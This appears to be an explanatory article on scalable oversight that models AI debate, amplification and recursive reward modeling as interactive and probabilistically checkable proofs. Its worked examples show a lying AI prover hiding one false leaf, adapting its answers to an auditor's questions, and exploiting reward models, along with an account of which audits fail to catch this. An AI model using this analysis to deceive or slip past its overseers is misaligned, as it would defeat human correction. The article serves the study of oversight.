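# Static checkable proofs and interactive proofs as models of AI debate and amplification

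## Provers, verifiers and the oversight schemes they model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily or reliably check. Training a model requires someone to reward its good outputs and penalise its bad ones, which is hard when the outputs are too long or too technical for that person to judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where a person would have to read the whole contract and judge every passage to produce a single training label. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions.

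Mathematicians faced this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in one day. *The Mathocalypse*, published the next day by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), noted that humans had understood almost none of the results and that some came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can settle whether such a proof is right before anyone understands it. But no comparable checker exists for contracts or research plans, where human judgement decides what counts as correct.

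Since the 1980s, researchers in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, have examined how a weak but trustworthy checker can verify a claim that it could not work out itself. Researchers now use the results as models of AI oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the theory might establish about an oversight scheme: when it has desirable equilibria, when it provably cannot work, and how large its errors can get.

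### Provers and verifiers

The prover, here an AI system, is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim. The verifier (or judge), here a person or a model of a person, is the weak, trusted party that decides whether to accept it. A proof is a static certificate if the prover writes all of it down before the verifier chooses which parts to read. In an interactive proof, the verifier exchanges messages with one or more provers before deciding, so later questions can depend on earlier answers.

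A proof system must be complete and sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines these properties using two error probabilities, c and s. Completeness means that if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − c. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, whichever prover it faces. The definition also requires c + s to be less than 1, which rules out a verifier that ignores the proof. If such a verifier accepts every claim with probability q, its errors are 1 − q and q, which add up to 1.

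Completeness concerns only the honest prover, while soundness covers all possible provers, including ones with strategies that nobody has thought of. The error s need not start out tiny, because repeating the protocol reduces it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the honest prover always succeeds and a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3. If a verifier runs such a protocol 20 times and accepts only if every run succeeds, a cheating prover gets through less than once in three billion attempts.

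### Five complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. Theorists count a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Five classes matter for the oversight schemes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the shortest road route between two towns.
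- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A wedding seating plan that keeps all feuding relatives apart may be hard to find, but anyone can check one quickly.
- MA is like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and make rare mistakes. Think of a clerk who receives two factors of an enormous number and tests the multiplication by comparing remainders after division by a few randomly chosen numbers.
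- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, however long the computation takes. Deciding who can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one, because a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory.
- NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check: a seating plan for 2³⁰⁰ numbered guests, say, where one page of rules determines who may sit beside whom.

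Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, but whether NP is larger than P remains open.

### Three schemes from 2018

Three proposals from 2018 give the human supervisor some help from AI.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, puts these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. At first the model answers at random, so the person has to answer without its help. Once the model has learned to answer easy questions, the person can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

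Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with this model. In the recursive version, agents trained in earlier rounds help the user evaluate the next agent. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels could have helper agents summarise the plot and check the grammar, each of which is easier than writing the book.

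*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In all three schemes, the AI systems play the prover and the person plays the verifier. All three are also training methods, and most of the protocol is no longer used once the model is trained. A model trained by debate can state its answer without debating it, and a model trained by amplification need not split questions the way the person did. A guarantee about the protocol therefore covers only the answers that went through it, and whether the model behaves as well on other questions depends on how it generalises.

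Such protocols have little track record. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether the three proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise.

### A count with one false leaf

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the task of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. A computer can test any one number quickly, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best algorithm they knew of takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. With n = 6, the example is small enough to write out.

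Alice, an AI system, claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are actually 18. She backs her claim with an argument tree, which splits a claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, down to leaves that the verifier can judge. Her tree has 64 leaves, each stating whether one of the numbers is prime. The other 63 nodes are sums, each adding the counts for two neighbouring ranges. The lowest sums cover pairs of numbers, and the top one, six layers above the leaves, covers the full range.

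Everything in the tree is consistent except the leaf for 51, which Alice calls prime although 51 = 3 × 17. The extra prime carries upwards, so six of her totals are wrong too:

| Range | Actual number of primes | Alice's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 51 | 0 | 1 |

But each wrong total is the correct sum of the two figures below it. This matters for a verifier that relies on local checks, which test one step of an argument using only that step and the statements it directly rests on. All 63 sums and 63 of the 64 leaves pass, so only one of the seven false statements fails its check.

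The verifier might look for the bad leaf by testing steps at random, or it might rely on an opponent, Bob, to keep halving the range until only leaf 51 is left. With 64 leaves, it could also check everything. With n = 300, the tree would have more leaves than the observable universe has atoms, but only 300 layers of sums.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Results about these schemes offer guarantees of quite different strength, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

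Soundness against every prover is the strongest guarantee. Whatever Alice writes or answers, the verifier accepts 19 with at most a small stated probability. This requires no assumptions about what Alice wants or how her developers trained her. Chen and colleagues distinguish statistical soundness, which holds even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against those that run in polynomial time. Soundness of this kind is not always available. Guan and colleagues cite proofs that efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations that consult an oracle, which answers queries but whose workings nobody can inspect. This is a serious restriction because theorists use oracles to stand for human judgement.

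Debate has a weaker guarantee, correctness under optimal play. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both sides play optimally. In the example, Alice's best opening is 18, because if she opened with 19, a perfect Bob would lead the judge to the leaf for 51. If Bob cannot tell that 51 is composite, or gains nothing by pointing it out, play is not optimal, the theorem does not apply, and 19 may well win. According to Chen and colleagues, debate in practice needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any given setting.

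The third kind is correctness by induction, where the total is right if every leaf and every sum is right. Leike and colleagues make this sort of argument for recursive reward modeling. If training yields an aligned agent at each level and errors do not build up from one level to the next, one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, much as one proves a statement about all natural numbers. They leave open whether errors do build up. By itself, the argument offers little against a lying AI, because Alice needs only one false leaf to break the premise, and the induction gives no probability that anyone will notice.

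### Complexity classes as analogies

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to describe how far supervision could reach. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, give the AI systems unlimited computing power, and ask which questions the training signal could settle. A judge who answers questions directly covers P, one who checks a single agent's answer covers NP, and one who judges debates with polynomially many turns covers PSPACE. The paper describes these arguments as "analogies only", and its authors do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They use the analogy to suggest that the supervisor's weakness need not be the bottleneck, in which case the remaining limits would be the models' capacity and people's ability to train them.

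Nobody can write a person down as an algorithm, so human judgement is modelled as an oracle. A proof-system result relativises if it holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chen and colleagues point out that the result for debate relativises, while the classical theorem that a single prover can reach PSPACE does not. This is a reason to add a second prover when the judge is human.

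A scheme's complexity class also depends on how one models it. Irving and colleagues match amplification to PSPACE because they allow questions to be split only to polynomial depth. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, an Alignment Forum post about idealised versions of these schemes, allows exponential depth and puts both amplification and recursive reward modeling at EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, while keeping debate at PSPACE. This difference does not imply that amplification will produce more capable models than debate.

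The comparison with P and NP needs similar care. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, and they cite the common belief that P and NP differ as support. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of that belief, which theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP itself. By contrast, Guan and colleagues mention AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case. If those results hold up, the gap between finding and checking solutions may be smaller than many theorists had assumed. Even a full proof that P and NP differ would concern worst cases and checkers that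 never make mistakes, so it could not be used to estimate how often a tired person misses an error in a long document.

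## Random checks of a written proof

A verifier can pick random steps in a long argument and check only those. If a fraction d of the local checks would fail, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − d, and k independent random checks all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ.

In Alice's tree for the primes up to 64, only one of the 127 checks fails. So d is 1/127, and 22 random checks catch her about 16% of the time. To catch her 90% of the time, the verifier needs 292 random checks. This is more than the 127 in the tree because random draws can repeat. If the verifier avoids repeats, it needs 115 checks, about nine-tenths of the tree.

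Checking some steps more often than others does not help. Alice can overcount by one by calling any of the 46 non-primes prime or by adding one to any of the 63 sums, so she has 109 places to hide an error. However the verifier distributes its checks, at least one of those places gets 1/109 of them or less, and a prover who knows the distribution will put the error there. For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, a verifier that had made a billion random checks per second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 10⁶⁴ chance of finding a single false leaf.

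If any falsehood in a proof makes a tenth of the possible checks fail, 22 random checks catch a false proof just over 90% of the time (0.9²² is about 0.098), and 44 catch it 99% of the time. These numbers are the same for a proof of any length.

Some problems have this property by definition. Lecture notes from EPFL, a Swiss university, describe logical formulas made of many clauses, each with three yes/no variables. The problem includes a promise that either some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, or every setting violates at least a fraction ε of them. The verifier picks about 1/ε clauses at random and reads the proof's values for the three variables in each. With ε at one tenth, it reads 30 bits and accepts a false proof with probability at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ordinary arguments come with no such promise, but for a large class of problems the prover can rewrite the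 proof so that the promise holds.

### The PCP theorem

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a string of bits that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. In a lecture at MIT, Kalai (2023) described how the prover turns an ordinary proof into a longer one so that the verifier has to read very little of it.

Arora and Safra proved an early version of the PCP theorem, and Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, proved the full one. It covers every problem in NP. For some fixed number q, there is a polynomial-time verifier that handles a statement of length n as follows:

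- It flips on the order of log n coins to choose where to look.
- It reads at most q bits of the proof, however large n is.
- If the statement is true, some proof makes it accept with probability 1.
- If the statement is false, it rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

The number of coins limits the length of the proof. A verifier that flips c log n coins has only about nᶜ possible outcomes, and each outcome leads it to read at most q bits, so a proof longer than q × nᶜ bits would contain bits that it never reads. Repeating the check 20 times reduces a soundness error of 1/2 to below one in a million. Kalai notes that theorists have since reduced q to three, though with a weaker guarantee per round, and that one could in principle write out even a proof of Fermat's last theorem for a reader who looks at three bits at a time. The verifier must still read the whole statement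 being proved, since a single unread word could change the claim.

Researchers reduced q to a constant in several steps. As Arora and colleagues recount, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy first had a verifier for NP in which the number of coins and the number of bits read were each a power of log n. Feige and colleagues reduced both to about log n times log log n. Arora and Safra then reached log n coins and about the square root of log n bits. The number of coins probably cannot go much lower, because if P and NP differ, no PCP for all of NP can use substantially fewer than log n coins while also reading substantially fewer than log n bits.

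*A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for graph colouring. The claim is that three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary proof lists the colour of each point, and each local check compares the two ends of one line. If the claim is false for a network with a million lines, a colouring may still fail on only one of them, and random checks would almost never find it. In the rewritten form, any attempted proof of a false claim fails a constant fraction of the verifier's tests.

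### How an encoding spreads one error

The Hadamard code, also called the Walsh–Hadamard code, shows how rewriting can do this. If 1 means "prime" and 0 means "not prime", the correct string for leaves 51 and 52 of Alice's tree is 00, and Alice's is 10. The code replaces a string with a table that has one entry for each subset of its bits. An entry is 1 if its subset contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

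| String | Neither bit | Second bit only | First bit only | Both bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows differ in exactly two of the four places, or half. The fraction is the same for strings of any length, because changing one bit changes every entry whose subset includes that bit, and half of all subsets do. If Alice encodes all 64 leaves, her one false leaf changes half of the table.

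A cheating prover may not write a valid row. Alice might submit 0100, which differs in one place from each of three valid rows and so doesn't commit her to any of them. To catch this, the verifier uses the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, which *Linearity Testing* (Harsha and Grochow, 2007) presents as a first tool for building PCPs. The verifier picks two subsets at random, x and y, and forms a third, x + y, from the bits that lie in exactly one of them. It then reads the three entries and checks that those for x and y add up to the one for x + y, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Valid rows always pass, while 0100 fails for 6 of the 16 ordered pairs of subsets. In general, a table that differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its places fails with probability at least δ.

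Alice could still submit a valid encoding of the wrong string, here 0011. To check for this, the verifier picks a random subset of the leaves, computes whether it contains an odd number of primes, and compares the result with Alice's entry for that subset. If a single leaf is wrong, half of all subsets expose it, so ten random subsets all miss it with probability 1/1024.

The verifier reads only ten bits of Alice's proof for these ten comparisons, but it must test about 32 numbers for primality for each one. The encoding reduces how much the verifier has to read, but the verifier still has to know what the right entry would be. It can do this for problems in NP because the statement is short enough to read in full and each constraint is a simple formula.

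In the standard construction, the constraints are quadratic equations, which involve products of two bits. The prover supplies one Hadamard table for its solution and a second for the products of all pairs of bits. The verifier tests both tables for linearity, checks that the second matches the first, and checks whether the solution satisfies the sum of a random subset of the equations. If the solution violates any equation, it violates the sum with probability one half. These checks take a constant number of queries, but the table for a string of n bits has 2ⁿ entries, so the construction needs polynomially many coin flips. Harsha and Grochow describe reducing this to logarithmically many as the eventual aim of their course.

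Low-degree polynomials spread errors using far less space. For example, in arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101, any four values placed at four different points determine a unique polynomial of degree at most 3. The encoding lists this polynomial's values at all 101 points. If a prover changes one of the four original values, the new polynomial agrees with the old one only at the other three points, so 98 of the 101 values change. The general fact concerns polynomials over a field, which is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. A non-zero polynomial of degree d over a field of q elements is non-zero on at least a fraction 1 − d/q of the points. Amireddy and colleagues call this the crucial reason why such polynomials are so useful in PCPs.

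To check that a table of values comes from a low-degree polynomial in several variables, the verifier asks for a second table that lists the polynomial along every line. It then compares the two tables at a random point on a random line. If they nearly always agree, the first table is close to a low-degree polynomial.

In theory, PCPs are no longer too complex or too long to use. Amireddy and colleagues give pseudocode for the verifier and the honest prover that takes about a page each, and there is a Python implementation and a version of the proof in Lean. Gay and Jeronimo (2026), in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT*, reduced the length to about n log n bits for a circuit with n gates and wires. It is still not known whether length proportional to n is possible. Gay and Jeronimo also start from the fact that random sampling may miss a violation in a single place.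 Their prover adds auxiliary tables, tied to the first table by equations that the verifier can test, so that one wrong entry either breaks an equation or forces a constant fraction of the entries to be wrong.

### Why the prover has to write first

Random checking doesn't work if Alice learns, before she writes the proof, which places the verifier will read. As Kalai puts it, a prover who knew that the verifier would look only at bits 17, 22 and 25 could supply just those three bits. The honest prover may know the rules for choosing places, which in many PCPs depend only on the length of the statement. But the outcome of the coin flips must stay secret until the proof is complete.

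It is just as bad if Alice makes up her answers as the questions arrive. In the linearity test, she can answer the first two questions however she likes and then give their sum as the third answer. She passes every time, even though her answers don't come from a fixed table. The soundness of a PCP holds for every string fixed in advance, but it doesn't cover a prover who chooses her answers after seeing the questions.

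An AI system that hands over a complete report before an auditor draws the sample meets this condition for the report itself. If the auditor then asks it to explain a passage, it can fit its new explanation to the question. Guan and colleagues describe the same danger for proofs that are too long to send. The verifier has to ask the prover for specific bits, and the prover's second answer may depend on the first question. One remedy is to split the questions between provers who cannot communicate.

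### One prover and random numbers

A verifier can still trust a prover who answers live if each answer commits the prover before the verifier makes its next random choice. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Arora and colleagues credit to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan and to Shamir, rests on this idea. IP is the class of problems for which a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier through conversation. Because this class equals PSPACE, one untrusted prover can prove to the verifier, for example, who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

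The first step is arithmetisation, which rewrites logic as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas agree with the logic on zeros and ones, but they also have values for other numbers.

Suppose that Alice claims that "x or y" is true for all four settings of x and y, when in fact it is true for three. The verifier wants to check her total without going through the settings, and the two of them work modulo 101:

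1. Alice has to send a formula for the total over both values of y, with x left open as X. The correct one is X + 1, which gives 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, for a total of 3. To defend 4 she has to send something else, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in for X. Alice's formula now commits her to 15, while the correct value is 8.
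3. Alice has to send a formula for the case x = 7 with y left open as Y. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 15. The correct formula, 7 − 6Y, gives 8, so she sends 7 + Y instead.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 40, and works out x + y − xy at x = 7 and y = 40 for itself. The result is 70 modulo 101. Alice's formula gives 47, and the verifier rejects.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so in each round the random number hides Alice's lie with probability at most 1/101. Over both rounds, her lie goes undetected at most 2% of the time, and a larger prime makes this chance as small as the verifier likes. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings but only n rounds. Problems in PSPACE also alternate between "for some" and "for all", and the full protocol handles these with products and extra steps that keep the polynomial degrees low.

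A verifier could use this method to check Alice's count of the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ without help from Bob. Testing whether a number is prime is an ordinary computation, so both sides can write it as formulas and turn those into polynomials. The verifier can detect a wrong total without searching for her false leaf, because a wrong total leads, with high probability, to a wrong value at a random point, where the verifier can compute the correct value itself.

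### When a person judges the leaves

If we replace the formula with a lawyer's opinion on whether a client should sign a contract, x and y could stand for two optional clauses. The lawyer can answer for all four versions of the contract, but the last step of the protocol requires an answer for x = 7 and y = 40, which don't correspond to any contract.

This problem arises when human judgement is used as an oracle. The oracle answers meaningful questions, but nobody can inspect it to find the formula it computes. The proof of the PCP theorem has the same problem, because it also has to express the verifier's constraints as polynomials. The Hadamard table needs only zeros and ones, but to check one of Alice's entries against the truth, the verifier needs the correct answers for a random half of the leaves. If each answer is a human judgement, this saves only half of the human work.

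In 2025, Irving (one of the inventors of debate) and Marshall proposed a heuristic for the alignment team at UK AISI that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it holds whatever oracle the parties share. As a further reason for this requirement, Guan and colleagues say that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

Irving and Marshall do not define "non-relativising result", and they allow that someone may find a useful application that contradicts their heuristic. They would welcome one, because techniques that do not relativise are often stronger. They also limit the heuristic to messy settings where the verifier is something like a person. Other methods are available where a program can check the answer, as with mathematics in Lean.

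Relativising is also not enough to make a result useful. The shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but the model still treats the provers as ideal reasoners. Real AI systems have intuitions that they cannot fully explain or check, and modelling those intuitions requires a second oracle.

### What one prover cannot do

The known proofs fail with an oracle, but a cleverer protocol might still work. For random oracles, which answer every question by an independent coin flip, theorists have ruled this out in increasingly general results. Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE, which are equal without an oracle, almost certainly differ when all parties share a random one.

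*On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) extends the negative results to any useful PCP. Without an oracle, a verifier can check a computation of t steps in time that grows with a power of log t. With a random oracle, there are t-step computations that no PCP verifier can check in substantially fewer than t steps. For some problems with solutions of length about t, the verifier also has to read on the order of t bits of the proof, even if it may run for any polynomial in t. The results carry over to interactive proofs. For the second kind of problem, they also hold when the oracle is only roughly random, within a statistical distance of about 0.12.

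Settling for computational soundness, which only requires that cheating provers with limited computing power fail, does not avoid this limit for random oracles either. Much of modern cryptography relies on computational soundness, including the succinct arguments used on blockchains, which are short proofs that take little time to check. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that for some t-step computations, the verifier needs on the order of t oracle queries, and that for some problems where the prover has to supply a solution, the prover has to send on the order of t bits. Both bounds hold even when the prover and verifier interact.

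Their proof compares two oracles that differ in a single answer. Suppose, for example, that a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. In the first scenario, the lawyer would approve them all. In the second, the lawyer would reject one clause, chosen at random, and Alice knows which. She behaves exactly as an honest prover would in the first scenario, so her messages give no clue about where the bad clause is. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 50 clauses, it finds the bad one with probability 5%, and otherwise everything it sees is the same in both scenarios. Completeness requires the verifier to accept the good contract, so it accepts the bad one nearly as often.

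This argument applies to any protocol with one prover, whatever questions are asked. It also means that the odds are the same as in plain sampling. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching it, and no encoding can improve on that because Alice does not need to lie about anything else. A second prover can help by pointing to the bad clause, if it can find the clause and wants to reveal it.

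How well this applies to people depends on how closely a person resembles a random oracle. Someone who objects to a clause about late fees will probably object to a similar clause elsewhere, whereas a random oracle's answer to one question carries no information about any other. This difference might matter because, as Chiesa and Liu suggest, a verifier that could learn the oracle from a few questions could replace each consultation with a program that imitates the answers, and the usual methods would apply again. But for an AI overseer, the difficult cases are likely to be the ones that a model of human judgement predicts badly, and the prover could exploit the model's errors.

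Structure in the oracle does not always help, either. IP = PSPACE still holds if the parties can also consult a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial that agrees with it on ordinary questions and has values everywhere else. But Chiesa and Liu proved that no useful PCP system covers all computations that consult a random low-degree polynomial. Barbara and colleagues point out that standard cryptography does give succinct arguments for this oracle, if computational soundness is enough. They also list constructions for other specially structured oracles, including one that signs its random answers. A person could in principle sign answers too, but nobody knows how to get consistent answers from a person to questions outside the ordinary ones, such as a question about a contract with x = 7.

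The other solution is to restrict the computation to robust tasks, where a false result requires many wrong judgements. The contract is hard to check because it isn't robust: one clause decides the outcome. Sampling works on robust tasks for the same reason that 22 checks were enough when a tenth of all possible checks would fail.

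## Amplification and recursive reward modeling as proof trees

Training by amplification produces a tree similar to the argument tree Alice wrote for a verifier. A person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer them, and each part can itself be split. If someone records the questions and answers, an auditor can check a few at random, much as a verifier reads random places in a written proof.

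### How amplification works

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles. One of them is equivalent to following notes between 64 lockers. Each locker contains a note with a locker number, and no two notes have the same number. The task is to find, for example, which locker someone reaches by starting at locker 5 and following 13 notes.

The expert, who in the intended use is a person, asks the model where six moves from locker 5 lead, rather than tracing all 13 moves. If the model answers 31, the expert asks where six moves from locker 31 lead. If the answer is 12, the expert opens locker 12 and reports the number inside.

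Irving and colleagues divide this process among a questioner who picks the subquestions, an answerer who answers them, and a checker who combines the replies into an answer to the original question. Here the expert is both questioner and checker, and the model is the answerer.

Four processes run at the same time during training:

1. The expert answers randomly drawn questions with the model's help. The system stores a transcript of each: the question, every subquestion with the model's reply, and the final answer.
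2. A second model learns from the transcripts to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers.
3. This imitation expert answers many more questions, again with the model's help, which saves the real expert's time.
4. The model trains on the questions and final answers from the third process, so that it learns to give in one go the answer that took an expert and several calls to the model.

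The expert can work out two or three moves without help, so the model learns those answers first. The expert then uses them to answer questions about four to seven moves, which the model learns next, and so on. The random questions have to include every kind of subquestion the expert might ask, because the model will get no practice at any kind that is left out.

Each round splits a question only once and the model answers the subquestions directly, so nobody ever writes out the whole tree. The model can answer a question about where six moves lead because earlier rounds split that question too.

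The model learned all five puzzles, and was at worst modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the correct answers. Each puzzle took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But the expert was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

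### How recursive reward modeling works

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification that uses rewards instead of imitation. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge without help. This agent then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. Each helper may summarise data, solve a subproblem or interpret the new agent's internal workings.

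For example, a user training an agent to write research papers could judge the papers with help from a second agent that reviews them. The reviewer checks whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper reports them accurately and whether the result is new. To train the reviewer, the user has to judge its reviews, and a simpler agent can help with that. The question "How good is this paper?" is then at the top of a tree of smaller questions.

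The user has to break the evaluation into parts that cover every aspect, because the new agent may handle an unassessed aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a breakdown and another could point out what is missing.

The scheme also relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since a user who cannot answer one cannot judge a bare "yes" either. They propose that the user also ask for an explanation, the equivalent of a certificate in a proof system, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

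### Auditing the tree

Suppose a developer stops training and has experts split a question into smaller and smaller parts until they can answer each part directly. Each node of the resulting tree records a question, its subquestions with their answers, and a final answer. An auditor can check at any one node whether the final answer would be right if all the subanswers were. An auditor who does this local check at random nodes is reading a few places in a long certificate.

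The comparison holds best if the developer writes down the full tree before the auditor picks any nodes. Ordinary training leaves only separate one-step transcripts, so an auditor who wants to see the steps behind a recorded answer has to question the model afterwards. Questioning the model can work just as well if the developer freezes it, fixes its random choices and puts each question to a fresh copy that has not seen the others. The model's reply to every possible question is then settled in advance, as if it were already written in a table. If the same copy answers several questions, it can adapt its later replies to the earlier questions.

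A complete record can still be hard to check because some questions depend on earlier answers. If the model wrongly says that six moves from locker 5 lead to locker 20, the expert's next question will be about locker 20. If the model answers that one correctly, an auditor who looks only at that answer will find nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their single-prover proof system. The verifier can confirm an answer with one call to the oracle, but it may need the answers to many other questions to tell whether the question was the right one to ask.

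The tree also lacks the encoding that a PCP relies on to make one error show up in many places. Experts choose subquestions because the answers are useful, and at most they can add some cross-checks. In a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a network, the program that played the expert queried the model for the first stop and tested whether that stop was next to the starting point. If it wasn't, the program returned a question mark instead of a distance. A neighbouring stop in the wrong direction would still pass this test.

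Omissions are even harder to catch. If nobody asked about late fees when reviewing a contract, the tree has no node about late fees for an auditor to sample. The auditor could find the gap only by checking the parent node and noticing that a question is missing.

### Imitation and reward

Training works like a series of random local checks. Suppose the model in an amplification scheme makes Alice's mistake about 51, and all its totals are consistent with that mistake. To count the primes from 33 to 64, the expert asks the model about each half of the range, and the model answers 4 for both. The expert adds these to get 8, which is also what the model would have answered, so training corrects nothing. Training corrects the model only when the question is about 51 itself, because the expert can answer that without help.

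If the tree has only 64 leaves, training will soon reach this question, and later rounds will correct the wrong totals. Training will never reach most of the leaves in a tree with 2³⁰⁰ of them, so the model's accuracy on a given number depends on how well it generalises.

Unlike imitation, reward gives the model a reason to prefer errors that auditors miss. An agent trained to satisfy its evaluators loses no reward for an error they overlook, and may gain some if the error makes its work look better. Leike and colleagues show this in Atari games, where researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores rose while the agent's game scores fell sharply. Continued feedback during training lets the user correct such loopholes, if the user can see them.

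An error rate that an auditor measures on a model trained by imitation may therefore not carry over to a model trained on rewards. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important uses of amplification will also involve a learned reward, which may make the two schemes more alike.

Amplification also differs from a PCP in who chooses the questions. A PCP verifier chooses its queries at random after the prover has finished writing the proof. In amplification, the expert chooses the subquestions, though for most of the training data a model imitating the expert does. These choices are neither random nor designed to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues therefore say that standard amplification assumes lying is harder than questioning a lie, where the questioner is human. They propose training the questioner as the answerer's adversary, which makes amplification similar to debate.

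### What one error costs

Amplification, like recursive reward modeling, offers correctness by induction but not soundness against a cheating answerer. If the expert makes no mistakes and the model learns every answer exactly, the answer at the top of the tree is correct, however deep the tree is.

Small departures from this ideal add up quickly. Take a tree in which each question has three subquestions and there are six layers below the top. It has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 nodes. Suppose that each node independently has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, meaning one that makes the top answer wrong:

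| Layers below the question | Nodes in the tree | Chance that all are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 13 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 40 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 121 | 88.6% |
| 5 | 364 | 69.5% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 33.5% |

The whole tree is right only about a third of the time. An auditor who checks 50 random nodes and never misjudges one finds an error in about 5% of trees (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A clean audit is very weak evidence that a particular tree is right, raising the probability only from 33.5% to 35.2%.

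For the whole tree to be right 99% of the time, the error rate at each node would have to be about 1 in 109,000. To show this by sampling with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check roughly 326,000 nodes in a row without finding an error, which is the number of nodes in 298 complete trees.

Random audits are better suited to measuring a model's average error rate over many trees. If that rate were 0.1%, 3,000 checks would find about three errors. But a low average is weak evidence against cheating, because a cheating answerer could be accurate on every question except the one where it benefits from lying.

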